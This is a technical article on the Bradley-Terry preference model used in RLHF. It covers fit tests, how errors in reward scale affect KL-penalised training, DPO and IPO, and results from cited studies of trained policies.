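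In the 60-to-40 example, the Nash equilibrium is always to write X, because X wins both of its direct comparisons, so 40% of people always get their last choice. But Rawat reports a proof by Gölz and colleagues that, when annotators have different preferences, fitting one Bradley-Terry model to them causes an unavoidable loss of welfare, while Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee.

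Ge and colleagues keep a reward function but fit it differently. Their method gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by a majority. It then builds a ranking from the highest score down, skipping any choice that no weighted sum of the features could produce or that would contradict a unanimous preference. This prevents the reversal described earlier, but it needs a reliable majority for every pair, and most preference datasets have only one vote per pair.

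### Learning without a known link function

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes that a utility exists but not that the link function is known. The function only has to increase with the utility gap, treat the two options symmetrically and meet some smoothness conditions. The algorithm trains the language model without a reward model.

At each step, the algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates outputs from the old and new versions. Annotators or an AI judge then compare batches of these outputs. If the new version wins a majority of the votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so the algorithm doesn't need to convert a choice rate into a utility gap.

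The method needs a large number of judgements. One part of its error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes per step, so halving that part takes 16 times as many votes. Another part depends on the number of outputs in each batch, because one lucky output can make the worse version look better. Larger batches reduce this risk, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to judge them accurately. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and for a model with 8 billion parameters that square root is nearly 90,000. The method is more plausible for small control policies, or with a cheap AI judge, than for human feedback on a large language model.

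It doesn't help with cycles or mixed groups either, because a single utility still has to explain every choice. Even the 90% example violates its assumptions. The gap between A and C is wider than the gap between A and B, so any curve that keeps rising would give A a higher win rate against C than against B.

### Testing the fit

The most direct test is to collect many independent judgements of each pair among three responses, A, B and C, and check whether the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C equal those for A over C. In the 90% example, the sum is 4.39, but the log-odds for A over C are 2.20. With 100 judgements per pair, the difference of 2.20 has a standard error of about 0.58, so the misfit would be clear.

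Smaller departures are much harder to detect. If the noise is normal and the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, the log-odds differ by only 0.42, and each pair needs about 1,300 judgements before that difference is twice its standard error. This departure also does little harm to the predictions. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) treats detecting such departures as a formal hypothesis test.

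Counting cycles requires only one judgement per pair, but some cycles are due to chance. If three responses are equally good and different people judge each pair, a quarter of the results are cycles on average. For the wine-stain responses, the rate was 13%. Under Bradley-Terry, the average rate can't exceed 25% for any utilities, so a higher rate in a large sample is evidence that the model doesn't fit, though a lower rate doesn't show that the model is right.

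The direction of the cycles is more informative. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. One kind of cycle has a single wide upset, in which C beats A while the other two choices go as expected. The other has two narrow upsets, in which B beats A and C beats B. Bradley-Terry gives both kinds the same probability, whatever the utilities. In the 90% example, the first kind occurs 8.1% of the time and the second 0.9%. With normal noise and utility gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the figures are 1.6% and 2.5%. An excess of the first kind therefore suggests lapses of attention, while an excess of the second suggests noise with thinner tails than the logistic curve assumes.

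A developer can add up these counts over thousands of triples from different prompts. The assumed order has to come from a separate source, such as an earlier reward model, because choosing it from the same votes would bias the counts. The order doesn't have to be correct, since Bradley-Terry predicts equal counts whichever order is assumed.

Calibration on held-out pairs tests the reward model's predictions. The developer groups pairs by predicted probability and checks how often people chose the favoured response in each group. In the 90% example with equal numbers of each pair, people would choose the favoured response 90% of the time both where the model predicted 83.7% and where it predicted 96.3%. Overfitting can also make predictions too extreme, so the developer should first multiply all reward gaps by one constant, fitted on separate pairs. If the errors still follow a pattern, the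 logistic curve probably has the wrong shape for these data.

A model can be well calibrated even when preferences form a cycle. For the three equal groups, Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer lists the two responses in random order, people choose the first one half the time, so the predictions look perfectly calibrated even though every pair splits two to one. Checking calibration separately by topic, length difference or the models that wrote the responses can reveal some of these errors.

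Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong statistical dependence between the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt may also indicate that Bradley-Terry is misspecified, for example when an annotator creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one. They prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if the two responses are independent, as when a developer takes the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the response.

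This test can raise false alarms. If one language model writes both responses and people choose exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, the chosen and rejected responses are generally still dependent, because whether a response wins depends on its opponent. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some independent process would give the same choice rates. Pukdee and colleagues also note that independence is hard to test in high-dimensional data such as text.

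A more practical check is to train one reward model on pairs of similar responses and another on pairs of very different ones, using equal amounts of data, and compare their reward gaps on a common set of responses. If Bradley-Terry holds and both models have enough data, the gaps should agree apart from random error, which the developer can estimate by training several models on random halves of the data. A larger disagreement could mean that Bradley-Terry fails or that the networks generalise differently from the two kinds of pair. In either case, the rewards depend on the choice of pairs, so the developer should collect comparisons of the kind of responses that the reward model will score.

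## How errors of scale reach the trained system

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still get the gaps between their rewards wrong. When the ranking is correct, the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits, problems in which a system picks one action in each situation and receives a reward for it.

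Developers also use reward functions in ways that depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. The table shows how three changes to a reward function affect each use. None of the changes alters the order of responses to the same prompt. A policy here is a language model, treated as a set of probabilities for the possible responses to each prompt.

| Use of the reward | Add a constant for one prompt | Multiply all rewards by one positive number | Stretch part of the scale |
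|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training with a fixed penalty for leaving the starting model | No effect | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| Training with a fixed limit on distance from the starting model | No effect | No effect | Changes the policy |
| Comparing two policies' average rewards | No effect | No effect | Can reverse the result |
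| Keeping responses above a threshold | Changes what passes | No effect if the threshold moves too | No effect if the threshold moves too |

### Picking the best response

If a developer samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. If the rewards of A, B and C change from 2, 1 and 0 to 200, 1 and 0, the developer still keeps A. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for this purpose. Ordinary classifiers also beat Bradley-Terry on noisy labels when used this way.

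Reinforcement learning would also need only the order of the responses' scores if the policy only had to maximise the reward. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, the best policy would then always write the highest-scoring response. Such a policy has no variety and exploits any response that the reward model overrates, so developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model.

### Training with a penalty

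Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the standard objective. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y and π(y) for the trained policy's. Training maximises the average, over responses the policy writes, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If we write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and another policy. It is highest when the two policies are equal, so the solution is

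π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of the policy writing A rather than B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The unit of the reward matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 in A's favor makes the policy choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. When β is small, even slight errors in the reward have large effects on the policy. If β is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the gap changes the odds of choosing A over B by a factor of 2.7.

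A developer can compensate for a wrong unit by tuning β only if the unit is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If noise is twice as large on the wine-stain prompt, the fitted gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the policy prefers A 62% of the time instead of 73%. Lowering β to correct this would push the policy too far on every other prompt.

Kallus (2025) in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* considers a fixed limit on the average divergence instead of a fixed β. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number then leaves the policy unchanged, because β changes in proportion to meet the limit. Stretching or compressing only part of the scale still changes the policy. Suppose responses A, B and C start out equally likely. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If compression at the top of a rating scale changes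 the rewards to 2, 1.8 and 0, a policy with the same divergence from the starting model produces them 54%, 42% and 4% of the time.

*InfAlign* (2024) uses only the order of the rewards. It replaces each reward with its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores higher than 80% of them gets 0.8. Any change to the original rewards that preserves their order leaves these ranks the same. However, the ranks have the same spread on every prompt, so a trivial difference in wording on one prompt can count as much as a dangerous error on another.

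### Trade-offs between prompts

Training maximises the average reward over prompts, so a policy can do worse on one prompt if it gains enough on another. Suppose half of the prompts ask about a drug dose and half ask for a poem. A safe answer about the dose has a reward of 3 and a dangerous one has 0, while a lively poem has 5 and a dull one has 4. Replacing each reward r with 2^r keeps all four responses in the same order.

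| Policy | Dose | Poem | Average reward | Average of 2^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Safe (3) | Dull (4) | 3.5 | 12 |
| Q | Dangerous (0) | Lively (5) | 2.5 | 16.5 |

P has the higher average on the original scale, but Q has the higher average on the new one. A completely flexible policy would give the safe answer and write the lively poem, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts, and the penalty limits how far it can move. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a training run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

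Two reward functions rank all policies in the same way only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every prompt, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. The constants that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined therefore don't affect the ranking, but using different units on different prompts can change it.

An impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm can always find the best policy from data that record only which response is better. Two developers might agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about whether a better answer about a drug dose matters more than a better poem. They would supply identical labels, so no algorithm could find the best policy for both.

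Bradley-Terry gaps don't solve this problem, because they measure how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. These prices put every prompt on one scale, if people can meaningfully price improvements they don't actually buy.

### Filtering by a fixed threshold

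Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping every response that scores above 3. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for this because their scores typically fall between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. Rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, with no set threshold for an acceptable response.

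Bradley-Terry rewards can have any constant added to them for each prompt, which causes errors when a developer keeps responses whose rewards pass a fixed threshold. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt, for example, lets worse responses to that prompt pass. A developer can still use these rewards to keep the best of ten responses to each prompt, because the constant doesn't change their order, but this keeps one response even when all ten are bad.

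A threshold requires a common order of responses across prompts and a known point on the scale. It doesn't require equal steps between scores, because applying the same increasing function to all the rewards and the threshold leaves the same responses above it. To check a Bradley-Terry model for the common order and the known point, a developer could have people mark a sample of responses as acceptable or unacceptable, then see whether one cut-off works for every kind of prompt.

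### DPO makes the same assumption

DPO, which trains the policy on choices without a separate reward model, relies on solving the penalised-training formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO removes the reward model but still converts choices into rewards.

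Errors in that conversion therefore carry over directly to the policy. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose A over B, and the starting model produces both equally often. The fitted policy's odds of producing A rather than B are 73 to 27 with β = 1, but about 21,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. If the vote is unanimous, the fitted odds are infinite for any β.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the reward gap and a target of 1. A unanimous vote then gives a gap of 1, and a vote of 73 to 27 gives 0.46. This prevents infinite gaps, but it makes the gap proportional to the margin of victory, which is another assumption about how votes relate to utility.

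DPO can fail even when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, if the policy isn't flexible enough to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that the result then depends on how often each pair appears in the data, as it does for a misspecified reward model. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making the first more likely makes the second less likely.

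Suppose θ starts at 0 and almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. With β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Penalised training on the true rewards, with the same policy and β, would raise the probability of the best response to 66%. DPO would also raise it, to 51%, if almost all the comparisons were between the first and second responses.

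To reduce this problem, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number to the reward of each training response. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change the solution of penalised training on a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after training with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with the new method.

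A more flexible policy can't correct for preferences that no utility explains. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit as the difference between the log-odds for A over C and the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. In the earlier example with choice rates of 90% for all three pairs, the difference is 2.20. The average square of these differences appears in an upper bound on DPO's excess loss and, under extra conditions, in a lower bound too. A larger network reduces the other part of the upper bound but leaves this part unchanged.

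Wills and colleagues also prove that DPO's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the 90% example, with equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit has an excess loss of 0.024, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 22 percentage points. The actual shortfall is zero, because the fit orders every pair correctly.

This accuracy is weak evidence of what the policy writes. A pair counts as correct if training raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. If the preferred response goes from 1% to 2% and the other from 50% to 60%, the pair counts as correct, although the policy still writes the worse response 30 times as often. A pair can also count as correct when both probabilities fall.

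With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a fully flexible policy, DPO gives two responses the same odds as penalised reward training, even when the preferred response ends up less likely. If A has a reward 1 higher than B but the starting model produces B ten times as often, both methods with β = 1 leave B 3.7 times as likely as A. This undesirable result comes from the penalty and the starting model, and DPO's derivation never requires A to be more likely than B. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the methods when they conclude from similar cases that the two are equivalent only if the best penalised policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

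Kallus shows how to drop the logistic curve while keeping a single utility. If people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, the two utility gaps are equal under any strictly increasing curve, and the gap between A and C is twice as wide. With enough varied comparisons, such relations determine the utilities except for their unit and a constant for each prompt. Neither matters under a fixed limit on divergence. One of Kallus's methods fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy and selects the policy with the highest likelihood. It still assumes the same curve for every prompt, so it can't correct for prompts that are unusually hard to judge.

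### Evidence from trained policies

Most comparisons of choice models measure only the reward model's accuracy. A few also evaluate trained policies, usually with another model or an automatic test.

Razin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reward model only needs to order responses correctly. They treated ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward, then compressed its scores without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of responses written by the starting policy. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, in three separate runs.

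The compressed reward ordered every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. This happened because it gave similar scores to the responses the starting policy usually wrote. The variance of its rewards on these responses was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes learning slow, however accurately the reward model orders responses. For the first few passes through the data, some of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

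Across these runs, the increase in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed reward. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes began to fall. Wide gaps between rewards therefore speed up learning, but they don't prevent the policy from learning the wrong thing.

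Whitfill and Slocum tested whether data on the strength of preferences improves a policy. Their method resembles IPO, but the target for each pair is the stated payment instead of 1. In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact reward gap between responses for their method and only the preferred response for DPO. Their method achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Most of the advantage came from pairs with wide gaps. However, the labels had no noise, and the reward model that supplied them was also used to score the results.

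Five people then made over 25,000 payment judgements and reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. The next table shows how policies trained on these data performed on held-out pairs and on Arena Hard.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
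| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two policies are about equally accurate overall, but the one trained on payments is right more often where people said the difference was worth more. We would expect this if the payments contain information about importance. The effect is modest, and both policies have very low win rates on Arena Hard.

Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise in the difference between two responses is logistic. It doesn't restrict how the gaps themselves vary from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the model is wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model doesn't require them to.

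Wang and colleagues compared policies trained with plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO on the same human comparisons. They also used their best reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margins | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO with weights | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 |
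| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three versions of DPO score within a point of one another, less than the standard error of about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Margins and weights can produce much wider gaps than the plain loss, but the tuning of β may have cancelled differences in overall scale. The researchers tuned it separately for each version and chose 0.01 for plain DPO and 0.001 for the others. PPO and REINFORCE finished 26 points apart on Arena Hard with the same reward model, so the choice of training algorithm can affect results much more than the choice of loss.

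None of these experiments isolates the effect of scale errors in human feedback. To do that, a developer could train policies on several versions of one reward model that rank responses in the same order but with different gaps between their rewards, tune β for each, and have people compare the policies' responses. If the policies did equally well, the order would be enough in practice for those prompts, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it.
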